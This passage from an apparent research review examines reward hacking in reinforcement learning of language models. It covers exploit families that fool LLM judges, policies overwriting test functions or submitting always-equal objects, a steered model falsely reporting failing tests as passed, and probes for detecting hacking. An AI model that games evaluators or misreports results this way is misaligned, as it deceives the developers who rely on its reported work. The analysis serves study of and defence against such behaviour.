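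Blocking the exploit family that originally won delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Lyu and colleagues' timing formula suggests why the delay was so short and when it might be longer. If the leading family starts with four rewards per step and the runner-up with three, patching the leading family postpones exploitation from about step 67 to about step 91. If the runner-up starts with only 0.4, the formula predicts exploitation after step 700, though this is far outside the range of the data behind it. The benefit of a patch therefore depends more on how often the next flaw is already being rewarded than on how bad the patched flaw was.

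### When a second exploit displaces the first

A policy can also move from one exploit to another when the evaluator stays the same. Lyu and colleagues saw a second family of exploits take hold later in six of their runs, and a family had been blocked in only one of those six. The clearest cases come from the experiments where they seeded only two families into the starting policy. The table lists all six of these runs, with the judge's false-positive rate for each family before training.

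| First family exploited | False-positive rate | Step | Other seeded family | False-positive rate | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 61% | 60 | Claim of correctness with a sham explanation | 90% | Never |
| Claim of authority | 61% | 50 | Claim of correctness with a sham explanation | 90% | 70 |
| "{" | 69% | 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% | 50 |
| "{" | 69% | 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% | 170 |
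| Claim of correctness with a sham explanation | 90% | 60 | Imitation of a system message | 30% | Never |
| Claim of correctness with a sham explanation | 90% | 50 | Imitation of a system message | 30% | Never |

In the three runs with a later exploit, that exploit had replaced the original by step 300. The later exploit's exposure before training was 0.89 to 1.46 rewards per step, lower than that of any family that became established in the main runs.

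This happens because GRPO compares each output with an average. In the second run in the table, the judge accepted about 21 per cent of the policy's outputs at the start. It accepted claims of authority 40 percentage points more often than that average, and sham explanations 69 points more often. But claims of authority made up 2.2 per cent of outputs and sham explanations only 0.4 per cent, so claims of authority received about three times as much reinforcement in total.

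The average acceptance rate rises as claims of authority spread. If they make up 90 per cent of outputs and the judge accepts 20 per cent of the rest, the average is about 57 per cent. Claims of authority are then only 4 points above the average, while sham explanations are 33 points above it. Each sampled sham explanation is therefore reinforced about eight times as strongly as a claim of authority, so sham explanations can start to replace claims of authority.

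An exploit family therefore replaces the dominant one only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still produces it. In all six runs with a second exploit, the judge accepted the later family more often in the period between the two events. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted sham explanations more often than claims of authority, but the policy no longer produced sham explanations, so claims of authority remained dominant. In the last two runs, the dominant exploit already had the higher false-positive rate, so the other family had no advantage.

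Takeovers make it harder to tell what effect a patch had. In the fourth run, 130 steps separated the two exploits. If a developer had made an unrelated change to the judge in that interval, the switch would have looked like a response to it. Comparing a patched copy of the policy with an unpatched copy from the same checkpoint, as Beigi and colleagues' design allows, guards against this mistake.

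### Another exploit or honest work

A patch also lowers the average reward. Suppose that 60 per cent of a policy's outputs use exploit A, 5 per cent use exploit B, 10 per cent solve the problem and 25 per cent fail. The evaluator accepts all but the failures, or 75 per cent of outputs. The formula given earlier for groups of eight gives each accepted output an advantage of about 0.54. If the developer blocks A, the evaluator accepts only 15 per cent of outputs, and the advantage of each rises to about 2.23.

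The patch makes each remaining accepted output count about four times as much, whether it uses B or is an honest solution. Honest solutions are twice as common as B here, so they receive more reinforcement and their lead tends to grow. On a harder problem, where the policy finds an honest solution only 0.5 per cent of the time, B starts ten times as common and has the advantage. The same patch can therefore lead to honest work on one problem and to exploit B on another. Because learning on one problem carries over to others, the overall outcome depends on the mix of problems.

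*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes policies that turned to honest work and then to another exploit within a single run. Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The policies could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested this. Wu and Tang present this setup as a controlled stress test, since a real developer could withdraw permission to overwrite the function.

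The runs went through three phases:

- **Failed hacking, up to about step 10.** From the start, a large share of outputs replaced the tests. But the replacements contained new test cases that the policy's own program failed, so these outputs earned only the 0.5 for compiling.
- **Honest attempts, from about step 10 to step 25.** The policy mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
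- **Successful hacking, from about step 25.** The policy replaced the tests again, this time with code that reported success whatever the program did. This soon dominated.

The pattern appeared with both models and in all five random seeds. The evaluator stayed the same throughout, so the early exploit did not lose its reward to a patch. The policy attempted the early rewrites often, but even at first they rarely passed, while the later ones were less frequent but passed reliably.

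Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts indirectly refined the policy's understanding of what would pass, which made the later exploit possible. Their experiments do not test this directly. Alternatively, the policy may have occasionally produced the successful kind of rewrite from the beginning, and training took about 25 steps to make it common. With 256 outputs per step, even a one-in-a-thousand rewrite would appear about once every four steps. Counting the successful rewrites in the first ten steps would help decide between the two explanations.

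Wu and Tang's experiments on the cause of the rebound are more informative. They first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. The Phi policy kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. The Llama policy, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. This matches Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation took hold only on hard problems, but easier problems may differ in ways other than how much reward honest solutions earn.

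Wu and Tang therefore also limited honest reward directly. They capped the number of correct outputs per step that could contribute to the weight update, testing caps from 50 down to 10. With lower caps, the honest phase was shorter and successful hacking started sooner for both models. The policies could still solve the problems, but training gave them less credit for doing so. This is good evidence that the amount of honest reward affects whether a policy stays with honest work after an exploit fails, though it comes from two small models and a single type of exploit.

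Removing the opportunity to hack did not by itself restore honest work once hacking had taken over. After training, Wu and Tang tested their policies on new LeetCode problems without write access. The Phi policy trained with write access solved 1.2 per cent of them, against 15.2 per cent for one trained without it. For Llama, the figures were 1.9 and 6.8 per cent. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the Phi policy trained with write access solved 57.3 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for its counterpart. It had therefore kept most of its general programming ability, and the damage was mostly on the kind of problem where it had learned to hack. The test involved no further training, so it does not show how quickly honest work would return if the developer closed the gap and continued training.

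Partly closing the gap reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In another set of runs, Wu and Tang asked a separate language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, whether each output appeared to exploit the evaluator, and penalised the outputs it flagged. With this penalty, the hack rate after training fell from 99.9 to 31.6 per cent for Phi and from 78.9 to 23.6 per cent for Llama. Without write access, the two policies solved 8.1 and 4.3 per cent of the LeetCode problems, so honest performance recovered about halfway to the level of policies that had never been able to hack. The best of Wu and Tang's own penalties, calculated from the policy's internal activations, reduced the hack rate to 24.9 per cent for Phi and 15.1 per cent for Llama.

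### Repairs that ended the hacking

Some developers have changed an evaluator and seen no further hacking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated smartphone apps, such as updating contacts or answering a question about the user's calendar. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of correct actions. It requires details such as email identifiers to match exactly and uses a language-model judge for free text.

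Froger and colleagues used an early version of this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the only action to check is the final message to the user, so success depended heavily on the language-model judge. The agent learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code-like text that contained no useful answer, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues then added a check on message style to every task. In follow-up experiments, they found that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

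The added check may have worked because it did not depend on the details of any task. It targeted a feature that every version of the exploit shared, so the agent could not escape it by changing the wording. But Froger and colleagues do not report hack rates, the number of runs, or how long the later training lasted. Although they report that the verifier agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of 450 attempts, these attempts came from various models running on the benchmark, not from a policy trained to satisfy the verifier. Such agreement is weak evidence about exploitation, because in Lyu and colleagues' experiments a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether a policy would exploit that judge.

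The other case, *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), describes the hacking itself in more detail. Su trained four models on each of four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In 12 of these runs, at least part of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared answers to factual questions with reference answers. The one run that went wrong was of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on the question-answering reward. The model stayed at its starting level for about 400 steps. Within a few hundred more, the share of its answers that the judge marked correct on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

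The answers had not improved. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3 per cent of the model's answers correct, but only 6.7 per cent contained the reference answer. The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of invented context. Su ran the judge on the same answers five times and got nearly the same result each time, so random variation in the judge did not cause the difference.

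Su also asked GPT-4o to add this kind of formatting to answers from other models without changing the content. In most cases, the share of answers that the judge marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. The judge therefore had the same weakness in all the runs that used it, but only one policy learned to exploit it during training.

Su replaced the judge's long prompt, which contained worked examples and detailed rules, with a five-line instruction to check only whether the two answers meant the same thing. The new judge also ran at temperature 0 instead of 0.5, which makes its verdicts less random, and had a shorter output limit. Su then trained many more models and saw no further reward hacking.

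Because these changes were made at the same time, the result can't show which of them mattered, or whether any did. Hacking was already rare under the old judge. If the true rate was one run in 12, another 12 runs with an equally exploitable judge would all be clean about 35 per cent of the time. It would take 35 clean runs to bring that probability below 5 per cent, and Su does not say how many runs used the new judge. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so an exploit that worked on it would raise both scores. A comparison with the reference answers, like the one that exposed the original problem, would be a better check.

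Su's later runs also started fresh rather than continuing from the policy that had hacked. So they test whether a new policy finds a flaw in the new judge, which is closer to Lyu and colleagues' masked runs than to Beigi and colleagues' branches. A policy that already writes heavily formatted answers might find a related flaw much sooner.

*Maco-RL* (2026) describes repairs made while training agents on a mixture of tasks. In one early run, agents retrieved reference solutions that the developers had accidentally left in the environment. They did so in 12.3 per cent of all attempts at one group of coding tasks and in 42.8 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers removed the solutions and protected the test files. Elsewhere in training, a lenient language-model grader had accepted invalid tool calls, and rewards had repeatedly collapsed. The developers tightened the checks,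 shortened the attempts and gave malformed calls no reward, after which training remained stable from step 170 to step 270. Stable training does not rule out hacking, however, and the developers again changed several things at once.

These cases show that a policy doesn't always find another exploit during the period its developers observe. They can't show how often repairs succeed, because developers may be more likely to publish a repair that worked than one that led to a less obvious exploit. A stronger test would change one part of the evaluator, continue training several copies of the same hacked policy, and score their outputs with an independent gold reward that could reveal unfamiliar exploits.

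Repeated patching can also fail when each patch is too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulates a society closing loopholes by training policies in environments that include pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and adding constraints as exploits appear. In five of these environments, training continued past 10 iterations to 100, and exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. Many constraints targeted the visible form of an exploit, so the policy could comply with their wording and keep the underlying scheme. By contrast, Froger and colleagues' style check covered a feature common to all versions of the exploit they had seen.

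A more accurate evaluator may still have gaps in its criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies medical and scientific tasks in which a verifier grades answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Stronger verifiers substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Where the rubric omitted an important kind of failure, stronger verification did not prevent reward hacking, because a verifier can apply every listed criterion correctly without penalising a fault that the list leaves out.

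## What the policy learns about its evaluator

A policy can move from a patched exploit to an open one simply because the open one still earns reward. It may also have learned something more general about what its evaluator accepts. To look for this knowledge, Beigi and colleagues questioned their coding policy throughout training and examined its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They conclude that training on a flawed reward teaches a capability they call Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME).

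PRIME consists of assessing whether a program solves the intended task, predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and identifying a way to earn reward without solving the task. If asked about the always-equal object in the sorting example, a policy with all three abilities could state that the program sorts nothing but will pass the tests because the object controls the comparison. Such a policy would not necessarily hack, since the same abilities would help it write programs that both pass the tests and solve the task.

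### Questions about fixed programs

The policy writes out its reasoning before each program, and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge that reasoning. They see the task, the reasoning and the program, but not the proxy or gold reward. They score each component from 0 to 5, based only on what the policy states or clearly implies in its reasoning.

Beigi and colleagues therefore also question the policy directly about finished programs. The policy sees the task and the program, but no test results, scores or earlier reasoning. The questions cover the three components in turn: whether the program solves the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether a concrete mechanism could let it pass despite failing the task. The same two judges score the answers from 0 to 5. When Beigi and colleagues divided all the scores into high (4 or 5) and low, the judges agreed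 94 per cent of the time, and their labels matched human annotators' labels on 92 per cent of 600 examples.

The direct-probe score, Φ, summarises the answers about hacks. Let D be a fixed set of hacks, each paired with its task and chosen with the same thresholds as the hack rate H. Let C, P and E be the judges' scores for correctness, predicted acceptance and the exploit. Then

Φ = (number of hacks in D with C ≥ 4, P ≥ 4 and E ≥ 4) / (number of hacks in D).

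If D held only four hacks, with scores (C, P, E) of (5, 4, 5), (4, 5, 2), (5, 5, 4) and (4, 1, 0), Φ would be 0.5. The (4, 5, 2) hack adds nothing to Φ because the policy predicts that the program will pass but cannot explain how. D stays the same throughout training, so a rise in Φ reflects a change in the policy, not in the programs.

### Which came first

In the run with all three flaws left open, Beigi and colleagues treated each component as having begun when its direct-question measure reached 0.25. Correctness assessment reached this level near step 27, prediction of acceptance near step 47 and exploit reasoning near step 103. Sustained hacking began near step 164. The components were only partly correlated. The correlation with naming an exploit was 0.58 for predicting acceptance but only 0.28 for assessing correctness.

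Beigi and colleagues read this order as a sequence in which the policy learns to judge solutions, then to model the evaluator, and only then to reason about exploits. The early part of the sequence is hard to interpret because the judges' rubric gives an assessment of correctness a 4 if it is clear and a 5 if it is also well justified, whether or not it is right. At step 40, after correctness assessment had supposedly emerged, the policy defended 82 per cent of the fixed hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning and acknowledged only 11 per cent as wrong. By step 200, these figures were 14 and 74 per cent. Step 27 is therefore when the policy began to give clear verdicts, which became accurate for hacks only much later.

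Φ is less vulnerable to this problem because a hack counts only if the policy also names a specific mechanism that lets the program pass without solving the task. An answer that defends the program as correct rarely names one. Late in training, Φ levelled off near 0.77, close to the share of hacks that the policy acknowledged as wrong (74 per cent).

Hacking counts as sustained only once it reaches a quarter of outputs, so the policy may have produced many hacks, and been rewarded for them, before step 164. Beigi and colleagues give an example based on the sorting task. At step 20, the policy calls the built-in sorting function. By step 40, it already submits an object that compares as equal to anything, and its reasoning treats equality with the expected list as a legitimate solution. At step 80, it is unsure whether this counts as a solution. At step 140, it states that the program does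 not sort but that the tests will accept it.

In this example, the policy uses the exploit before it describes it accurately. One example doesn't establish the usual order, but the onset steps don't rule this order out. Training could reward a policy for using an exploit long before a quarter of its outputs use it, and the policy could learn to explain the exploit as a result. Recording when the policy first earned a reward from each exploit would help show whether this happens.

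### Forecasting later hacking

Even if Φ rises because of early hacks, it could still be a useful warning. Beigi and colleagues found that sustained hacking began within about 20 steps when Φ was near 0.55, within about 40 steps near 0.35, and after more than 60 steps near 0.15. In the averaged runs, Φ passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. That lead time depends on the chosen thresholds, though Beigi and colleagues report the same order of events for thresholds near 0.35.

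Φ and the hack rate both rise during training, so Φ might not improve a forecast of later hacking based on the current hack rate. To check this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, sorted them by both measures, and recorded the hack rate 20 steps after each one.

| Current Φ | Current hack rate below 5% | Current hack rate in the middle band | Current hack rate 15–30% |
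|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| High | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In every column, checkpoints with a higher Φ hacked more later. Those that rarely hacked but had a high Φ reached a hack rate of 0.37, which was higher than the rate reached by checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 per cent of outputs but had a low Φ.

A better predictor than the current hack rate would be valuable, because in *SimHack* (2026) policies that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach frequent hacking sooner, and several parts of the training recipe changed the course of hacking. But the grid does not hold training time constant. Within a column, the checkpoints with high Φ probably come from later in training, when the hack rate is climbing faster. A checkpoint whose hack rate rose from 1 to 4 per cent in the last ten steps is in a different situation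 from one that has stayed at 4 per cent. A harder test would be whether Φ improves on a forecast that uses the recent trend in the hack rate. Many of the 200 checkpoints must also come from the same runs, so they provide much less evidence than 200 independent policies would.

Φ fell when Beigi and colleagues continued training with random rewards, so training time alone doesn't explain its rise. Across checkpoints, Φ had a correlation of 0.87 with misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Both measures rose during training, so this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

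Beigi and colleagues measured exploit reasoning separately for each exploit family in the three branches where one exploit survived a patch. The score for the surviving family rose 12, 15 and 17 steps before the corresponding hacks did. Nobody told the policy about the patch, so the rewards it received must have changed its answers.

Two explanations fit this lead. The policy may have learned what the evaluator now accepts and then acted on that knowledge. Alternatively, each update after the patch may have reinforced the surviving exploit, with the effect appearing in the policy's answers before its hack rate visibly changed. The same weights produce programs and answers, so practice in writing a kind of program can also improve the policy's explanation of it. The lead shows that the policy's elicited knowledge follows the evaluator closely, but not that this knowledge guided the choice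 of exploit.

### What the questions reveal to the policy

The wording of the direct questions reveals part of the answer. One asks whether "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness" would accept the program, and what that evaluator might miss. Another asks for a mechanism that would let a wrong program pass. The policy also sees the suspicious code. A competent code reviewer could do well on these questions without ever having hacked. Φ therefore measures knowledge that the policy can show when questioned but may not use when it writes a program.

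Beigi and colleagues' best defence is that the questions and programs do not change between checkpoints. A hint in the wording can explain why Φ is high at one checkpoint, but it cannot by itself explain why Φ rises from one checkpoint to the next, so something in the policy has changed. The policy may now take account of the evaluator as it writes, or it may only have become better at recognising a kind of program it often produces.

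Reasoning that the policy writes unprompted would be more direct evidence of what it uses. Throughout training, the policy showed all three components less often in this reasoning than in its answers to direct questions. The written reasoning lacked 32.7 per cent of the exploit recognition that appeared under direct questioning. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning understates what the policy has learned. But the same difference would appear if the questions led the policy to work out something it had not considered while writing.

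Other systems often acknowledge their hacks without being asked. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and a language-model judge looked for awareness in the runs that contained reward hacking. Six of the agents showed awareness in at least 88.4 per cent of those runs, but Kimi K2.5 showed none in 47.1 per cent of its 34 hacking runs. The form of awareness also varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 per cent of its hacking runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1.1 per cent. A comparison of models' written reasoning could therefore reflect how much each one writes about its hacks instead of how much it has learned.

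Evidence also suggests that models act on a grader more often than they mention it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examined two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. On tasks that test whether a model pursues its grader's approval, the checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. This fits Beigi and colleagues' view that written reasoning omits some of what matters, although the two studies used very different tasks and models.

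### Reading the components from activations

Beigi and colleagues' third measurement does not depend on what the policy writes at the time. They give the policy a direct question and record its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it begins to answer. They then use the judges' scores for the eventual answers to sort the examples. For each component, the direction is

v = (mean activation where the score is at least 4) − (mean activation where the score is at most 1).

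They compute these directions at step 200, when high and low scores are both common, and then freeze them. An activation from any other checkpoint scores highly if it points strongly along v.

The directions predicted the judges' scores well on held-out examples, with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for acceptance and 0.85 for the exploit (chance is 0.5). During training, the activation measures rose near steps 22, 43 and 96, four to seven steps before the direct-question measures. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference in timing, because the two kinds of measure use different scales and the onset of each depends on its threshold.

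A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting something other than the concept it is named for. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The probes were almost perfect on the original data. But when Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, the probes labelled 94.5 per cent of them as evaluations because they had learned the format. After training on examples that paired both formats with both purposes, the error fell to 7.2 per cent.

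PRIME's directions have a similar problem. The judges' scores define them, so they could capture anything that tends to precede an answer the judges rate highly, such as a readiness to write a detailed, sceptical review. They could also reflect surface features of particular hacks, since programs that use the same exploit share much of their code.

Several controls narrow these possibilities. Directions built from shuffled labels performed near chance, so the method does not find strong signals in arbitrary groupings. Directions built from coding success did worse than the PRIME directions, especially at predicting acceptance and naming the exploit, so general coding ability is not enough to explain the results. Beigi and colleagues also tested exploit families left out when building the directions. AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81, which is good evidence that the directions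 don't depend on one exploit's code. The signal persisted on programs that were not hacks. The judges' rubric also included an instruction not to reward length, but that doesn't exclude a direction for critical review in general.

In another control, the activation scores remained high, at 0.74 to 0.88, for examples where the policy's written reasoning omitted a component but its direct answer supplied it. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the directions do not merely reflect the written reasoning. However, they recorded these activations after the policy had read the question, which included a hint about a limited evaluator. The result shows that the policy has the relevant information by the time it answers, but not whether it had that information while writing a program.

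### Removing the directions

During programming tasks, Beigi and colleagues removed the part of the policy's activations that lay along the three PRIME directions, at one chosen layer for each component. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions, shuffled-label directions or coding-success directions. Adding the PRIME directions raised the hack rate. Removing them barely changed coding accuracy without the evaluator, from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44.

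This is the strongest evidence that the directions are related to hacking and are not just a way of describing answers. But honest solutions did not replace the missing hacks. Programs that passed the training tests and only some of the complete tests also became less common, and ordinary failures increased. Beigi and colleagues regard the result as evidence that PRIME plays a causal part in behaviour shaped by the evaluator, but not as a clean remedy for hacking.

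The result is also less specific to knowledge of the evaluator than it appears. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reduced hacking with a direction built from stories that contained no hacking. The stories were about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. The direction is the average activation for stories in which the task went badly minus the average for stories in which it went well. In Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, activation along this "task badness" direction rose over the ten turns before a hack on an impossible coding task.

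Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness lowered the cheating rate on one such task from 97 to 39 per cent. Subtracting a direction for desperation lowered it to 64 per cent, and one for nostalgia to 83 per cent, while a random direction had no effect. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. An intervention can therefore reduce hacking by making the model more persistent, without removing its knowledge of the evaluator. The pattern was different in GPT-OSS-20B, where task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that ended in a hack.

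A stronger dose eliminated Qwen's cheating on that task, but in 13 of 20 episodes the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. It still solved the possible version of the task in all 20 attempts, so a simple check of its coding ability did not reveal the damage. This side effect may be relevant to PRIME. When Beigi and colleagues removed a direction for correctness assessment, among others, ordinary failures increased while coding accuracy stayed almost the same. Their policy may likewise have become worse at detecting when its programs would fail. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for both the failures and part of the drop in hacking.

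### Size and instruction tuning

Under the same training, Φ ended at 0.10 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.62 for the 7-billion model and 0.78 for the 14-billion model. Hack rates also rose with model size. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended with similar values of Φ, between 0.60 and 0.65. Beigi and colleagues describe a size threshold below which neither PRIME nor frequent hacking develops, but three sizes are too few to locate one. The smallest model's low Φ could also reflect a general difficulty with explaining code.

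Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and usually includes some safety training, raised Φ in all three families:

| Family (7–8 billion parameters) | Φ, base model | Φ, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| OLMo | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The tuned Llama model had the highest Φ of these models but hacked less than the other two tuned models, at a rate of 0.48. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety behaviour partly kept it from using what it had learned. A simpler factor may also contribute, since instruction-tuned models are better at giving clear, complete answers, which the judges reward. Under either explanation, models with the same Φ can hack at different rates, so a developer using Φ as a warning would need to calibrate it for each model.

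### A shortcut direction instead

Wu and Tang reached a different conclusion by examining activations in the two small models that had learned to overwrite their own tests. They looked for three concepts: taking illegitimate shortcuts, deception, and evaluation awareness. For each concept, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding, with the two sentences in a pair differing mainly in that concept. They then computed a direction for each concept by averaging the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs. Each direction correctly ordered the two sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

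Wu and Tang then scored the policy's outputs along each direction throughout training. The directions themselves hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the originals (1 means identical), so any rise in the scores came from changes in the outputs. In both models, the shortcut score rose with the hack rate and was clearly higher for hacks than for other outputs. When the policy couldn't edit the tests, the shortcut score stayed flat. Deception scores rose modestly in both models, but the scores for hacks and other outputs overlapped heavily. Evaluation awareness scores rose moderately in Phi and stayed largely flat in Llama.

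Wu and Tang based the activation penalties mentioned earlier on this shortcut score. They standardised it within each group of outputs for the same prompt, giving a value z. When z was positive, their most effective penalty multiplied the reward by

1 − α / (1 + exp(−z)).

A successful hack normally earned 3.5. With z = 1 and α = 1, it would still earn about 0.94, more than the 0.5 for a program that merely compiled. With α = 2, it would earn about −1.62. This helps explain why Phi's final hack rate dropped from 84.0 per cent at α = 1 to 24.9 per cent at α = 2. The penalty also reduced the hack rate from 79.0 to 18.1 per cent for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 75.2 to 16.0 per cent for the one with 8 billion. These results show that the direction is a good detector of hacks, which can guide a penalty even if the policy doesn't use the direction when it hacks.

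Wu and Tang came closer to a causal test by removing the shortcut direction while the policy generated its training outputs. This lowered the final hack rate by about 28 percentage points for Phi, to 72.3 per cent, and by about 26 points for Llama, to 53.4 per cent. They conclude that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as a strategy based on awareness of the evaluator.

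### Why the two analyses disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the directions are named. Wu and Tang's published examples of evaluation awareness concern being watched or tested. One contrasts performing for an observer with solving an interesting problem for its own sake, whereas Beigi and colleagues ask what a particular evaluator would accept and why. A policy could know a test harness in detail without any change in how strongly it represents being observed.

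The shortcut examples are closer to PRIME. In one, the speaker notes that an evaluator checks for refusal keywords and plans to include them regardless of content. In the paired sentence, the speaker notes the same check but decides to write genuinely safe responses. Because both sentences describe the check, Wu and Tang largely remove knowledge of it when they take the difference, leaving mostly the choice to exploit it. Their shortcut direction therefore overlaps with exploit reasoning, but it cannot show whether the policy's knowledge of the evaluator grew during training.

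The two teams also measured at different points. Beigi and colleagues kept the program fixed so that their measure would not simply detect whichever exploit the policy had just written. Wu and Tang scored the policy's own outputs. They say the penalty score comes from the last token of the prompt, but then all outputs for the same prompt would have the same score. The scores differ between outputs, so they presumably include tokens that the policy generated. If so, a high shortcut score may partly reflect hack code the policy has already written. That would make the direction a better detector of hacks, but it would not reveal much about what led to them.

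The tasks also required different knowledge. Wu and Tang's policies could overwrite the test function, while Beigi and colleagues' policy had to get past a harness it could not see. Knowing what an evaluator checks is less useful when the policy can replace the whole check, so a weak evaluation-awareness signal in the overwriting task would be unsurprising even if both teams had used the same probe.

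Model size is a plausible but weaker explanation. Wu and Tang's main models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, which places them in size between the Qwen model that showed little sign of PRIME and the one that showed a good deal of it. These small models still hacked heavily, so frequent hacking does not require a high Φ in every environment. Representations of the grader seem to matter in much larger systems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable environments differently, and that this distinction grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

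Neither team applied the other's probes to its own models. The most important difference between the studies seems to be what their probes measure, because this would produce conflicting headline results even from identical policies. Running both sets of probes on the same checkpoints would test this. If the shortcut direction and PRIME's exploit direction rose together while the direction for being watched stayed flat, the two results would be compatible.

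## What remains when the true objective is rewarded

Beigi and colleagues tested whether rewarding the true objective stops hacking and erases what the policy has learned about exploits. They used further copies of their coding policy from step 180, when the hack rate was about 0.40 and Φ, the share of fixed hacks on which the policy shows all three PRIME abilities under questioning, was about 0.74. One copy trained on the gold reward, and another received a random reward between 0 and 1 for each program.

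Under gold reward, the hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03. Full solutions recovered to nearly half of all outputs. Φ stayed near 0.73 and ended at 0.71, so the policy could still explain the hacks it had largely stopped producing.

| Reward after step 180 | Later hack rate | Φ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proxy, unchanged | Near 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Proxy with all three known flaws repaired | Not given | 0.73 |
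| Gold reward | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Random reward | 0.04–0.07 | About 0.15 |

In another branch of the experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained on gold reward for 80 steps and then restored the flawed proxy. Sustained hacking (a hack rate of at least 0.25) returned in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it took to emerge the first time. They conclude that gold reward suppressed the use of exploits without measurably reducing the policy's ability to explain them.

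Suppressing a behaviour means making it rare under current conditions. Saying that a capability has been removed is a stronger claim, because it means the policy can no longer show the capability under questioning and would need about as much training to regain it as a comparable policy would need to learn it from scratch. Φ tests the first condition, and the rebound tests the second, but only if the comparison is fair.

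### Why gold reward leaves the knowledge in place

Suppose that, under gold reward, three of eight attempts at a problem solve it and earn 1, while two hacks and three ordinary failures earn 0. GRPO gives each solution an advantage of about 1.29 and each of the other five attempts about −0.77, so the update makes the hacks less likely, just as it does the ordinary failures. Because gold reward scores only the programs, the update has no term for how well the policy can describe the flaw that a hack would use.

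The direct questions never appear in training, so training changes the policy's answers to them only as a side effect. Some of these side effects may help, because a policy that can tell a real sorting program from a fake one has an advantage under gold reward, and this ability is one of the three components of Φ.

The pressure against hacks also weakens. As the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06, the log-odds of hacking (the logarithm of the hack rate divided by one minus the hack rate) fell by about 0.12 per step. Over the next 60 steps, they fell by an average of about 0.01 per step. One reason is that training can only penalize hacks that the policy samples, so it penalizes fewer as hacks become rarer. Another is that if every attempt at a problem earns zero gold reward, every advantage is zero and hacks aren't penalized. Beigi and colleagues' gold reward gives partial credit, which makes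 this less common, but some of the remaining hacks could still persist on hard problems. A flawed proxy reinforces hacking most strongly on these same problems, so hacks that persist there could easily spread once the proxy returned.

### How much the fast rebound shows

The comparison between 22 and 164 steps is imperfect because the two runs started from different hack rates. The re-exposed policy was already hacking in 3 per cent of its outputs. If each step used 256 outputs, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the restored proxy would have rewarded about eight hacks in the first step.

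A simple growth model can estimate how much this head start matters. Beigi and colleagues do not make this calculation; it only applies arithmetic to their figures. In logistic growth, the log-odds rise at a constant rate. The increase from 3 to 25 per cent in 22 steps gives a rate of

[ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.03/0.97)] / 22 ≈ 0.108 per step.

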